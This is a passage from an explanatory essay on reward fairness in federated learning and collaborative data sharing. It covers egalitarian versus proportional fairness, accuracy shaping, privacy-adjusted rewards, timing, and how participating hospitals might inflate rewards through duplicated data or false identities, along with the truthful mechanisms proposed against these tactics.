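|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1 | 80.8 → 79.0 | 18.8 → 31.1 | 100 → 100 |
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.3 → 87.7 | 43.0 → 69.9 | 95.7 → 94.0 |
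| Tweets | 1 | 65.1 → 66.5 | 15.9 → 23.0 | 100 → 100 |
| Shakespeare | 0.001 | 51.1 → 52.1 | 39.7 → 42.1 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

They also compared their method with the agnostic one on photographs of clothing, treating each type of garment as a party. Accuracy on shirts, the hardest type, was 66.0% with ordinary averaging, 71.4% with the agnostic method and 74.7% with their method at a high q. But accuracy on T-shirts fell from 85.9% with ordinary averaging to 82.1% with the agnostic method and 78.7% with theirs.

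According to *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021), the agnostic method's guarantee for new data depends on the party with the fewest examples, so it is weak for phones with a few hundred examples each. That paper groups phones together instead of protecting each one separately. Researchers still use the general approach. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) also assumes that the true mixture is unknown and may differ from the parties' shares of the data.

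Both methods determine how to train a shared model, whereas collaborative fairness concerns who gets which version of it. A federation could train with q = 1 and then give participants copies of different quality, but this would undo some of the equality.

### How unequal is ordinary federated learning?

In *Fairness in model-sharing games*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2021) compare egalitarian fairness with proportional fairness, under which a party with twice as much data should have half the error. Their reason for egalitarian fairness is that if a hospital has little data because it is poor, a joint model should narrow the gap. Their reason for proportional fairness is that if two hospitals have similar resources but one has spent far more of its budget on collecting data, similar errors would fail to recognise its effort. No model can satisfy both standards unless the hospitals have equal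 amounts of data.

They analyse a simple task in which each party estimates an average for its own population. If party j has n_j of the N examples, its expected squared error under federated averaging is

μ / N + σ² × [the sum over the other parties of n_i² + (N − n_j)²] / N²

The first term is random noise, which shrinks as the parties pool more data. The second is the mismatch between party j's population and the others', which affects a small party most because the joint estimate mostly reflects the other parties' patients.

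In their example, μ is 10, σ² is 1, and a small hospital has six examples. The errors from working alone (μ / n_j) are included for comparison:

| Larger hospital's examples | Small hospital: alone → together | Larger hospital: alone → together | Ratio of joint errors | Ratio of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.67 → 1.57 | 0.500 → 0.491 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 1.67 → 1.67 | 0.333 → 0.333 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
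| 40 | 1.67 → 1.73 | 0.250 → 0.251 | 6.9 | 6.7 |

In the last row, the small hospital's error is more than proportionally higher, but both hospitals would do better alone. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that under federated averaging, a smaller party's error can be more than proportionally higher only if some party would prefer to work alone. If each party instead gets the weighted average that suits it best, a smaller party's error is never more than proportionally higher.

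They also limit the inequality in the other direction. If the largest party has at most c × μ/σ² examples, no party's error is more than 2c + 1 times another's. In the first row, c is 2, so the limit is 5, and the actual ratio is 3.2.

Ordinary federated learning, in which everyone receives the same model, thus already favours large parties. As long as everyone gains from taking part, this advantage is no greater than proportionality would allow. Giving better models to parties that contribute more would increase it. However, the analysis measures contribution only by the number of examples.

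### Should the small hospital get the full model?

One argument for giving D the full model is that a worse model would harm D's patients, who had no part in deciding how many scans D would contribute. A patient of type 8 who goes to D may get a wrong diagnosis that C's scans could have prevented.

Luck also weakens the argument from desert. D has few scans because it is new, and its scans earn little credit because A and B happen to cover the same type. If D had been the only hospital with type 1, the same scans would have earned it three times as much. C's high value is also partly luck, because it depends on which patients live nearby and which other hospitals joined.

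Finally, withholding the model saves nothing. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) note in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* that, privacy aside, free access to existing data benefits society most.

The case for grading is that equal rewards could discourage hospitals from collecting and sharing data. A, B and C paid for scanning and labelling, and they may collect less next time if a hospital with almost no data gets the same reward. Karimireddy and colleagues add that even a party that means to contribute may hold back if it thinks others are free-riding. Rafi, Noor and colleagues (2023) likewise warn in their survey, *Fairness and Privacy-Preserving in Federated Learning*, that larger contributors may see identical models as unjust. If D competes with C for patients, C also gives up an advantage by sharing and might prefer to stay out.

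If C did stay out, D's patients would lose more than they do under mild grading. Without C, the joint model covers six types. With C and ρ = 0.2, D's model is worth 6.1 and everyone else's at least 9.3. The case for grading therefore depends largely on whether C would refuse to join, or collect less, if D got the full model. If C would do neither, grading harms D's patients and benefits only C, by protecting its competitive position. Hospitals that want grading for medical models should have to show that it is necessary, and they should consider paying C in money before grading.

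Several compromises move rewards towards equality. The parties can lower ρ, or raise β, the altruism setting in Xu and colleagues' masking method. Lin and colleagues' method gives strong contributors better models sooner but eventually brings everyone to the same quality. Hospitals could also agree on a minimum accuracy for clinical use and vary rewards by contribution only above it. This would protect patients, but hospitals at the minimum would get equal rewards even if their contributions differed.

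### Cost

One reason to reward spending instead of usefulness is that hospital A may deserve something for its costs even if B has the same scans. But a hospital that spends €100 to label a scan would then earn twice as much as one that produces the same label for €50, and both would earn something even if the scan were useless. Rewarding usefulness avoids encouraging this waste, but a hospital that spends money in good faith bears the loss if its data turns out to duplicate another's.

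Karimireddy and colleagues bring cost in as a matter of incentive. In their model, a party with m examples, each costing c, has a net benefit of a(m) − c × m, where a(m) is accuracy. One of their formulas for accuracy is

a(m) = a_opt − 2 × √(k / m)

where a_opt is the highest possible accuracy and k measures how hard the task is. (Accuracy counts as zero when the formula is negative.) Suppose a_opt is 0.95, k is 1 and each example costs 0.000125 on the same scale. A hospital working alone collects 400 examples and reaches 85% accuracy. It stops there because another example would add less accuracy than it costs. Its net benefit is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80.

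Suppose three such hospitals join a federation that gives every member the joint model. Once the group has 400 examples, no hospital has a reason to collect another, so the joint model is no better than the one each could have trained alone. If the hospitals' costs differ, only the hospital with the lowest cost contributes any data. Karimireddy and colleagues call this catastrophic free-riding.

Their remedy, accuracy shaping, works in three stages. Up to 400 examples, a hospital gets only the model it could have trained itself. Beyond that, each extra example raises the accuracy of its reward by slightly more than the example costs. The increases stop when the reward matches the joint model. In the example, each hospital contributes about 890 examples:

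| Arrangement | Total examples | Accuracy | Net benefit per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 400 each | 85% | 0.80 |
| Everyone gets the joint model | 400 | 85% | 0.80 for the one that collects, 0.85 for the others |
| Accuracy shaping | 2,670 | 91% | 0.80 |

Everyone ends up with the full model, because the threat of a worse one is enough to make them contribute. This is the most attractive way to reconcile grading with equality, but it assumes that any hospital can collect more examples at the same price. A hospital that can find only 300 patients never gets past the first stage, so it receives its own model back, which is about 83% accurate.

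The last column shows another difficulty with accuracy shaping. The hospitals' extra costs cancel out the extra accuracy, so they are no better off than they would be alone, and they would do at least as well under the arrangement that allows free-riding. Karimireddy and colleagues accept this because the gain goes to the people who use the model. Their main example is a government that requires makers of self-driving cars to share data. Unlike the parties themselves, a public authority has this reason to choose such a rule.

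Under accuracy shaping, a party that collects data cheaply has to contribute more than a party with high costs before it gets anything from the others, and it then gets less accuracy per example. Its net benefit is still higher, just as it would be if they worked alone, so it still has a reason to find cheaper methods.

Accuracy shaping can also let a large enough group divide the cost of a task that is too expensive for any one party, although someone may have to commit to contributing first. Under equal sharing, nobody would start collecting data for such a task.

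These results hold only if the organiser knows the costs and the accuracy curve, and every example is equally useful. Hospital C's rare scans do not meet the last condition, and Karimireddy and colleagues say that parties with different kinds of data may behave quite differently.

### Privacy

Sharing data also puts patients' privacy at risk. A hospital can reduce this risk by adding random noise to what it shares, but this makes its contribution less useful. *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which each party chooses its own level of protection, and parties that choose stronger protection receive lower rewards on average.

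They use differential privacy, which guarantees that the information a hospital shares would look much the same with or without any one patient's record. A number ε sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. The scheme works like this:

1. Each hospital computes its sufficient statistics, the summaries that the model needs, and adds noise with a variance proportional to 1/ε.
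2. The mediator values each coalition by how far its noisy statistics shift the initial beliefs about the model's parameters.
3. It computes Shapley values from these coalition values and applies the exponent rule.
4. It produces each hospital's model by reducing the influence of all the data by a factor between 0 and 1. At 0 the hospital gets only the initial beliefs, and at 1 it gets the full model.

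On average, the value in the second step equals the information gain. Data from n patients provide ½ log₂(1 + n) bits about the average change in a blood measurement, so the value of a hospital with 15 patients is 2 bits. If the hospital adds noise of variance 60 to the sum of its measurements before sharing it, the noisy sum is as informative as data from 15² / (15 + 60) = 3 patients, and the hospital's value falls to 1 bit.

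A hospital with 60 patients that adds the same noise keeps the equivalent of 60² / (60 + 60) = 30 patients, so its value falls only from 2.97 bits to 2.48. A small hospital therefore loses a much larger share of its value for the same protection, which adds to D's existing disadvantage.

Sim and colleagues tested the scheme with three parties on simulated data, California house prices and diabetes records. They varied one party's ε from 0.004 to 12.5 and kept the others' at 0.2. As that party weakened its privacy protection, its solo value, Shapley value and reward all rose, and eventually it received the full model. When it strengthened its protection, its reward model's predictions worsened much more slowly than those of a model trained on its own noisy statistics, so even a very cautious party had a reason to join.

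Individual rationality here guarantees only that a party's reward is at least as good as what it could learn from its own noisy statistics. A hospital that trains alone on its exact records might already have a better model. Sim and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. The problem is worst when the other parties also demand strong privacy, since the joint model then contains little information.

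The reduction in reward is mainly meant to discourage excessive noise, which makes the joint model worse for everyone. Without it, a party would have little reason to limit its noise. The reward doesn't compensate parties for the risk they take, so two hospitals that expose their patients to the same risk can get very different rewards if one has more informative data. The reward also doesn't depend on need. A psychiatric clinic may have good reasons for unusually strong privacy protection, but it would get a worse model for its patients as a result.

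### Joining early

Most reward rules assume that everyone joins at once, but hospitals may need months to clean their data or obtain permission. In *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing*, Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025) argue that parties who join early should get more. They argue that this would compensate early parties for taking a greater risk, since the project may never reach its target accuracy. It would also give parties an incentive to join early, when their data may persuade hesitant parties to join.

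Dividing each party's Shapley value by its waiting time would be simple but could leave a late party worse off than if it had worked alone. Chen and colleagues propose two other methods. In both, time period 0 is when the earliest party joins.

The first, reward cumulation, treats each period as a separate collaboration. A party's reward is

r_i = the sum over all periods τ of w_τ × φ_i(τ)

where φ_i(τ) is party i's Shapley value among the parties present in period τ, or its solo value if it has not yet joined. The weights w_τ are proportional to β^τ and add up to 1. A smaller β puts more weight on the early periods and so penalises late arrival more.

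The second method, time-aware valuation, changes the coalition values before computing Shapley values as usual. It splits each coalition's value into the parts that each subgroup creates only by working together. It multiplies each part by e^(−γt), where t is the joining time of the subgroup's last member, and leaves solo values unchanged. A larger γ penalises late arrival more.

Suppose that three hospitals are worth 1 each alone, 4 in any pair and 9 together. Each pair thus creates an extra value of 2. If all three join at time 0, each has a Shapley value of 3. If one joins at time 1, the rewards are:

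| Method | Each early hospital | Late hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Reward cumulation, β = 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Reward cumulation, β = 0.5 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| Time-aware valuation, γ = 0.5 | 2.61 | 2.21 |
| Time-aware valuation, γ = 1 | 2.37 | 1.74 |

Under reward cumulation with β = 1, the two early hospitals each get 2 in period 0 and 3 in period 1, while the late hospital gets 1 and then 3. The late start also reduces the early hospitals' rewards, because they have the late hospital's help for less time. With only two hospitals, both would lose the same amount, so the early one would get no more than the late one.

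Both methods require that separate groups be worth at least as much together as the sum of their separate values. A and B don't meet this condition, since each covers six types and together they still cover only six. Chen and colleagues handle such cases by valuing a group by how much everyone's joint model would lose without it. The Shapley values of A, B and C stay at 3, 3 and 4. But A and B are now worth nothing alone and 6 together, because the model loses their six types only if both leave.

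The results are odd. If B joins one period late and β is 1, the rewards of A and B both fall from 3 to 1.5, even though A joined on time. If C joins late instead, nobody's reward changes, so C, the hospital whose scans the group most needs, has no reason to join on time. Any non-negative reward would also satisfy individual rationality for A, because A's solo value is now zero, even though A could train a model worth 6 alone.

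Chen and colleagues measured value this way in experiments with three parties, one of which they delayed. On simulated data, the delayed party's data was slightly more valuable than the second party's and much more valuable than the third's. Its reward fell below the second party's when it joined at time 3 or later with β = 1 or γ = 0.5, and at time 2 or later with β = 0.7 or γ = 1, but it always stayed above the third party's. On California house-price data, where the parties' data differed more in value, delay never changed the ranking.

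In both tests, the late party's model also made worse predictions. With neural networks trained on handwritten digits, predictions generally got worse the later the party joined, but sometimes improved. The researchers attribute these exceptions to randomness in training and to the difficulty of selecting data that gives a model exactly the intended value.

Chen and colleagues make an exception for parties that the project cannot do without. If a coalition has value only when it includes two particular hospitals, those two get equal rewards no matter when each one joins. Otherwise, a specialist hospital's reward might shrink while it prepared good data, and it might decide not to take part.

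The case for rewarding early arrival is strongest when parties choose to wait. A hospital that is waiting to see whether others join can respond to a higher reward for joining now, but one that is waiting for an ethics committee or has not heard of the project cannot. A fairer rule might measure each hospital's delay from the date it has both an invitation and legal permission to join, so that it is penalized only for delay within its control.

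## Can parties raise their rewards by misreporting their data?

The reward rules so far treat every submitted dataset as genuine. But when a score determines the reward, hospital A has a reason to submit whatever scores highest, which may not be its real records. Sim, Fan and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. They look for rewards that satisfy truthfulness, meaning that a party expects its highest reward from submitting its real data unaltered.

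### Copies, invented results and tailored data

The simplest score is the number of records, which a hospital can double by sending each record twice. Information gain has a similar weakness. In the blood-measurement example, a hospital with three patients has a value of 1 bit. If it submits each record five times, the model counts 15 patients and the value rises to 2 bits, although the copies add no new information.

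Another score, volume, measures how much the patients' features vary. It is the square root of the determinant of XᵀX, where X is a table with a row for each patient and a column for each feature. With f features, submitting every row k times multiplies the volume by k^(f/2), so three copies of a table with four features score nine times as much as one. (Sim and colleagues give the factor as √k, which holds only for a single feature.)

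Volume doesn't depend on the results the model is supposed to predict, and neither does information gain in the regression models researchers proposed it for. So a hospital could invent its patients' results, to protect their privacy or spoil the model for its rivals, without lowering its score.

Testing the model on real patients exposes invented results, but a hospital that knows the test patients' results can tailor its data to them. Suppose a hospital has measurements of 2, 4 and 9 and knows that the test patients average 3. If it leaves out the 9, its average falls from 5 to 3 and its prediction looks perfect, but the joint model loses a real patient's data. Sim and colleagues conclude that, to encourage truthful reporting, a score has to depend on something the parties don't know.

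### Registering twice

A party can also raise its total Shapley value by registering more than once. If hospital A registers as two hospitals, each with A's scans of types 1 to 6, three registered parties share the six points for those types, and each gets 2. A's total Shapley value rises from 3 to 4, B's falls from 3 to 2, and C's stays at 4, even though the joint model is the same.

With m registrations, A gets 6m / (m + 1), which approaches its solo value of 6 as m grows. If A registers twice, B can do the same, which returns both hospitals to 3, but each would then gain from a third registration.

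Han, Wooldridge and colleagues prove in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (2020) that this pattern holds whenever data has diminishing returns and a copy adds nothing to a group that has the original. Extra registrations then never lower a party's total Shapley value, and the total approaches the party's solo value as registrations increase. Hospital C gains nothing from extra registrations because its Shapley value already equals its solo value.

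Registering twice raises A's total because it changes the weights. A adds 6 alone, 3 on average when it joins one other hospital, and 0 when it joins both. The Shapley value gives each of these numbers a weight of 1/3. When A registers twice, the weights in its total become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the total is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4.

Rules that put less weight on small groups are harder to exploit this way. Han and colleagues propose a Robust Shapley value, which lowers the Shapley weights for small groups and leaves the others alone. For the three hospitals, the rules compare as follows:

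| Rule | A registers once | A registers twice | A registers three times | B's reward if A registers twice | Total paid if everyone registers once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 2 | 10 |
| Banzhaf | 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Robust Shapley | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 7.33 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The robust rules remove A's motive to clone itself, but if A does so anyway, B's reward still halves under the Banzhaf and Robust Shapley values. The rules also don't generally distribute the full value of the model, and scaling the rewards up to do so can bring the motive back. After A's second registration, the Banzhaf values add up to 8.5, and scaling them to total 10 raises A's reward from 3 to 3.53. Burnat and Davidson (2026) likewise warn in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* that scaled and unscaled Banzhaf values can respond differently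 to false identities.

### Splitting data between accounts

A party can raise its reward by splitting its data across several accounts, without copying any of it. Suppose a model's value is the square root of the number of scans used to train it, and two hospitals have 50 scans each. The joint model has a value of 10, and each hospital's reward, its Shapley value, is 5. If one hospital registers as two hospitals with 25 scans each, its total reward rises to 5.45 and the other hospital's falls to 4.55.

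Qi and Zhu (2024), in *Mechanism for Collaborative Federated Learning*, prove a similar result for federations in which value depends only on the amount of data, with diminishing returns. They use a version of the Shapley value that lets parties choose how many examples to contribute. Parties contribute all their data but split it among fake identities, which slows down federated training. Their bound on the number of communication rounds grows with the number of identities to the power 3/4. If three hospitals had 10,000 examples each and gave every example its own identity, the bound would be 1,000 times higher than with one identity per hospital.

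Paying leave-one-out values removes this incentive. In the example with 50 scans each, a hospital would get 2.93 by joining as one party and a total of 2.68 by joining as two. But if both hospitals were honest, they would together receive only 5.86 of the 10 their model is worth, which is why Qi and Zhu describe the rule as robust but not budget-balanced.

Burnat and Davidson prove that no rule can pay registered parties their exact Shapley values and also remove every incentive to use false names. One example is enough to show this, in which two parties have data that is worth 1 together and nothing separately, so each gets 1/2. If one party splits its data between two accounts and the model needs both parts, there are three indispensable accounts. Each account gets 1/3, so the party with two accounts gets 2/3.

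Their defence is to group similar records, keep a representative of each group, and calculate values for the groups instead of the accounts. They tested it with eight parties and a simulated classification task. Under ordinary Shapley values, a party that spread copies over several accounts received 1.74 times its honest payment. Grouping reduced this to 0.96. When the party split distinct records among three accounts, it received 1.60 times its honest payment without grouping and 1.61 times with it, because the accounts had no matching records to link them. Only a version that was given the owner of each account reduced the figure to 1.00.

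When Burnat and Davidson set the similarity threshold too loosely, the method merged records from unrelated parties, and the gain from splitting rose to 1.84.

*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a group value that resists what it calls a shell company attack, in which a group splits itself up to raise its value. Resisting this attack does not by itself deal with copied or altered records, so a data market open to anonymous sellers would need defences against these too.

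Hospitals are easier to identify. Sim, Fan and colleagues assume that each party submits one dataset because a mediator can check business registrations. This assumption is reasonable for a small federation, but it doesn't settle whether a hospital with three legally separate branches is one party or three. The members should decide this before calculating rewards.

### Paying parties for predicting each other

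Identity checks don't reveal whether the records are genuine. If the mediator has no test patients, it can compare the parties' data instead. Under peer prediction, a party's reward depends on how much its data helps to predict the other parties' data. With two parties, A's reward is

r_A = log p(D_B | D_A) − log p(D_B)

where D_A and D_B are their datasets and p is the probability under a model they have agreed on. If B is honest, A expects its real data to predict B's best, so A has no reason to alter it.

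However, when there are only two parties, they always get the same reward, whatever they contribute. Suppose that A's data raises the probability of B's data from 10% to 20%. By Bayes' rule, B's data must also double the probability of A's data, for example from 30% to 60%. Both parties get log 2. The two parties in the example from Sim, Fan and colleagues would therefore get equal rewards, although their Shapley values are 0.098 and 0.066.

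With more than two parties, the rewards can differ, but each party is then scored against a different dataset, the combined data of all the others. Because peer prediction pools this data, A's reward is the same whether the data comes from one partner or five. The calculation doesn't include a party's contribution to smaller coalitions.

### A hidden test combined with semivalues

Sim and colleagues give the first mechanism with a proof that it achieves both collaborative fairness and truthfulness. It works for Bayesian models, which start from initial beliefs about the parameters and revise them in the light of data:

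1. The parties agree on the model, the initial beliefs, and how each party's data and the validation data depend on the parameters.
2. The mediator obtains a validation set T and keeps it secret.
3. Each party submits one dataset.
4. The mediator values every coalition C by v(C) = log p(T | D_C) − log p(T), where D_C is the coalition's pooled data.
5. It pays each party a semivalue whose weights are all positive, such as the Shapley value.

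The value in step 4 is the rise in the validation set's log-likelihood, the same measure as in the researchers' test with duplicated data.

To see why this encourages honesty, suppose the validation set has one patient, and a hospital's real data implies an 80% chance that the patient is ill. If the hospital submits that data, its expected log score (with natural logarithms) is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. If it submits copies that push the prediction to 95%, the expected score falls to −0.64, because the penalty is severe if the patient is healthy. If it adds noise that lowers the prediction to 60%, the expected score is −0.59.

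In general, if the real data implies probabilities p and the submitted data produces probabilities q, the expected loss from misreporting is

the sum over all outcomes of p × log(p / q)

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. Accuracy doesn't have this property. Predictions of 60%, 80% and 95% all lead to a diagnosis of illness, so all three would get the same score.

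Semivalues are harder to analyse because they depend on other parties' data. Party i's reward is a weighted sum of terms v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Its own data does not affect v(S), so it can only try to raise v(S ∪ {i}). If the members of S are honest, the pooled data produces the right probabilities only when party i is honest too. Honesty therefore maximises the expected value of every term and, since no weight is negative, the expected reward.

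This makes honesty an equilibrium, which means that no party expects to gain by misreporting while the others are honest. The proof requires that

- all parties accept the agreed model,
- the validation data really follows that model, and
- each party believes that the other parties' submissions follow it too.

A party that suspects its partners of cheating might earn a higher reward by distorting its own data to offset their misreporting. Solo values avoid this problem because they don't depend on what the others submit, but for the same reason they are not collaboratively fair.

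Sim and colleagues argue that the parties would all prefer the honest equilibrium. Under the Shapley value, the rewards add up to the value of the full group, and honesty maximises the expected total. This gives the group a good reason to choose honesty, but it doesn't rule out another equilibrium in which one party gets more and the others get less. The proof also assumes that parties care only about their rewards. A hospital that profits when its rivals' models are poor may accept a lower reward to damage those models.

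A party reports honestly if it submits its true dataset, which is the one that captures everything it knows, even if that differs from its raw records. For example, a hospital can honestly correct errors, or add mirror images of its scans if it knows that mirroring does not change the diagnosis.

### Five kinds of misreporting

Sim and colleagues tested the mechanism with three parties on four datasets: the simulated data from their redundancy test, heart disease records, power plant readings, and blood cell images. One party submitted either its true data or one of five alternatives, while the other two were honest.

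On the first three tasks, the party got its highest average Shapley value by reporting honestly. When it withheld data or added noise to its results, the other parties' Shapley values rose because the model depended more on their data. On the blood cell images, submitting three copies of everything gave the party a slightly higher Shapley value than honest reporting. The researchers explain that the model's prior was too uncertain, and the copies increased its confidence in predictions that were already good.

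They also ran tests with more parties. These are the cheating party's average Shapley values:

| What the party submits | Simulated data, 20 parties | Blood cells, six parties |
|---|---|---|
| Its true data | 0.01608 | 1.160 |
| Half of its data | 0.01099 | 1.116 |
| Data with noisy or wrong results | 0.01137 | 1.122 |
| Three copies of its data | 0.01605 | 1.167 |
| Its data plus invented examples | −0.00578 | 1.140 |
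| Data with noisy inputs | 0.00620 | 1.153 |

The paper presents honesty as the best choice in both tests, but in its figures for blood cells, copying again does better than honesty, though only by 0.6%. On the simulated data, the two do almost equally well. The mechanism therefore discourages copying much less than it discourages inventing data.

The penalties on the blood cell images are also small. A hospital that withholds half of its images loses less than 4% of its reward, so it may well withhold them if the burden of sharing them outweighs that loss. The proof's definition of truthfulness doesn't account for that burden.

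The incentive to report truthfully holds if the errors in the agreed model are small, but not if they are large. Suppose the hospital's data still implies an 80% chance of illness, but 20% of the validation labels are wrong at random. The chance that the label is "ill" is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The hospital would score best if the model predicted 68%, and could move the prediction towards 68% by withholding data or adding noise.

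In experiments by Sim and colleagues, adding enough noise to the validation results also made a partial or noisy dataset score higher than the true one. Honest submissions still did best after moderate changes to the formula used to simulate the validation data, but larger changes let some dishonest submissions do better.

They also let a second party cheat, which breaks the assumption about the others' submissions. Honesty usually remained the first party's best choice. But when the second party's data was very noisy, the first party could sometimes gain by duplicating its own data, because the copies outweighed the errors and improved the joint model. Putting more weight on small coalitions makes a party's reward less sensitive to other parties' cheating, but also less responsive to what the others contribute, and so less fair.

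### Limited budgets

Semivalues based on log-likelihood have no upper limit, so they can exceed a limited budget. The mediator can divide every semivalue by a number fixed in advance without affecting the proof. It can't safely divide by a number that depends on the submissions, such as the highest Shapley value. The exponent rule for model rewards does this, so the proof doesn't cover it.

If a scaled reward still exceeds the budget, the mediator has to cap it. In a test on the simulated data with a cap of 0.06, the party received the maximum reward whether it submitted its true data or three copies of it. Sim and colleagues conclude that a capped reward satisfies only a weaker form of truthfulness, in which misreporting doesn't raise a party's reward but may leave it unchanged.

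Even that can fail when luck affects the reward. Suppose the model initially predicted a 50% chance of illness and the hospital's data implies 80%. By reporting honestly, the hospital earns log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 if the patient is ill and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 if not, an average of 0.19. If rewards are capped at 0.3, the average falls to 0.06. If the hospital instead submits noisier data that produces a prediction of 67.5%, it earns the full 0.3 if the patient is ill and loses only 0.43 if not, an average of 0.15. Noisier data pays more because the cap limits the reward for a confident correct prediction but not the penalty for a wrong one. A large validation set would reduce the role of luck, and a mediator should set the cap high enough that it rarely applies.

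One condition for model rewards guarantees the top contributor the full model, so that party needs to contribute only enough to stay on top. Another keeps rewards from falling below zero, so a party with no data can submit random records in the hope of scoring well by chance.

### Doing without a validation set

If privacy rules prevent the mediator from obtaining its own patient data for testing, Sim and colleagues set aside part of each party's data, such as 25%, and use each part in turn as the validation set. A party's reward is the sum of its semivalues on the other parties' validation sets.

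The mediator has to leave a party's own data out when testing that party's contribution, because the party would otherwise control both the training data and the test data. For example, a hospital with two patients could submit two identical records, so that a model trained on one would appear to predict the other very well.

Scoring each party's data only on the other parties' tests weakens symmetry. Hospital A is scored on tests from B and C, while B is scored on tests from A and C, so two hospitals that contribute equally to every coalition may get different rewards. They are guaranteed equal rewards only if A's value on B's test equals B's value on A's test. Strict monotonicity still holds if a party's data becomes more useful on every other party's test.

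The three hospitals show how unequal the test scores can be. Suppose that each hospital's test covers the same patient types as the rest of its data, and that a coalition's value is the number of those types it covers. A and B each get 3 on the other's test and 0 on C's. C covers none of the types in A's or B's test, so it gets 0, although its Shapley value was 4 and no other hospital can replace its scans. A federation with specialist hospitals would need an independent test set that includes their patients.

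When the mediator set aside 25% of each party's data for validation, honest parties earned the highest rewards on the simulated, heart disease and power plant data. When it set aside 50%, duplicating data earned a higher reward than honesty on the simulated data, possibly because the copies restored some of the weight the party had lost to the split. The researchers therefore recommend small validation sets. A dishonest party can also harm others, because invented records in its validation set make their predictions look worse.

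### Truthfulness in federated training

The proof applies to a mediator that receives complete datasets, values them once and pays in money. In federated learning, the server receives only updates, which come from repeatedly reducing a training error rather than directly from a Bayesian calculation. The parties can also change their behaviour from round to round. When the rewards are models of graded quality, the maximum quality acts like a cap on the reward. Sim and colleagues leave this setting to future work, but they note that a party can gain by withholding rare data under the cosine gradient Shapley value, as hospital C could under similarity scores.

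A party may also cheat during the valuation itself to make its data seem more valuable. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) considers parties that each hold several blocks of data, with a separate value for each block. To value a block, the server must measure how well the model does without it, but the server can't see which data a party trains on. Suppose accuracy is 90% with all the data and would be 88% without one of party A's blocks. If A deliberately trains badly when asked to omit that block, lowering accuracy to 80%, the block's leave-one-out value appears to be 10 points instead of 2.

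The argument for semivalues assumed that a party can't influence the value that the mediator subtracts. That assumption fails when the blocks are valued separately, because A's other blocks contribute to that value. According to Burnat and Davidson, Shapley, leave-one-out, Beta Shapley and Banzhaf values are all open to this kind of manipulation. If hospitals need only one reward each, the server can avoid this particular attack by valuing each hospital's data as a whole.

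*Paying for agreement.* Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, adapt peer prediction to federated training. The parties' models label a shared set of public examples. If there is no such set, each party reports only whether its training raised or lowered each parameter. The server then pairs the parties at random and pays

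(1 if their reports on the same item match) − (1 if their reports on two different items match)

with 0 in place of 1 where they don't match. Subtracting the second term removes the benefit of agreeing by chance. Suppose that half of the examples show an illness and that two hospitals each label 90% correctly, making independent errors. They agree on the same example 82% of the time and on different examples 50% of the time, so each earns 0.32 on average. A hospital that always answers "ill" earns 0, and one that reverses all its labels loses 0.32.

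An older rule, correlated agreement, estimates which pairs of answers occur together more often than chance and rewards those pairs. Reversed labels are as strongly correlated with the truth as correct ones, so a party can reverse its answers and still earn the full reward. In an experiment by Witt and colleagues, one party reversed the signs of its updates. The joint model got worse, but only the new rule lowered that party's payment.

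The new rule needs an honest majority, because two hospitals that both reverse their labels still agree with each other. It also requires a "categorical world", in which matching answers occur more often than chance and every pair of different answers occurs less often than chance. Two hospitals that consistently use different names for the same tumour would violate this condition. Witt and colleagues argue that most federated tasks meet it or can be converted to meet it, even when the parties' data differs considerably.

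The payments reward agreement rather than contribution. With only two parties, both always get the same amount, as they do under the older form of peer prediction. A party can also gain by cloning itself, opening a second account that submits the same labels. The two accounts always agree, so when the server pairs them, each earns 0.5 on average instead of 0.32. This kind of payment can discourage random or reversed updates, but a federation that also wants collaborative fairness would still have to check identities and measure contributions separately.
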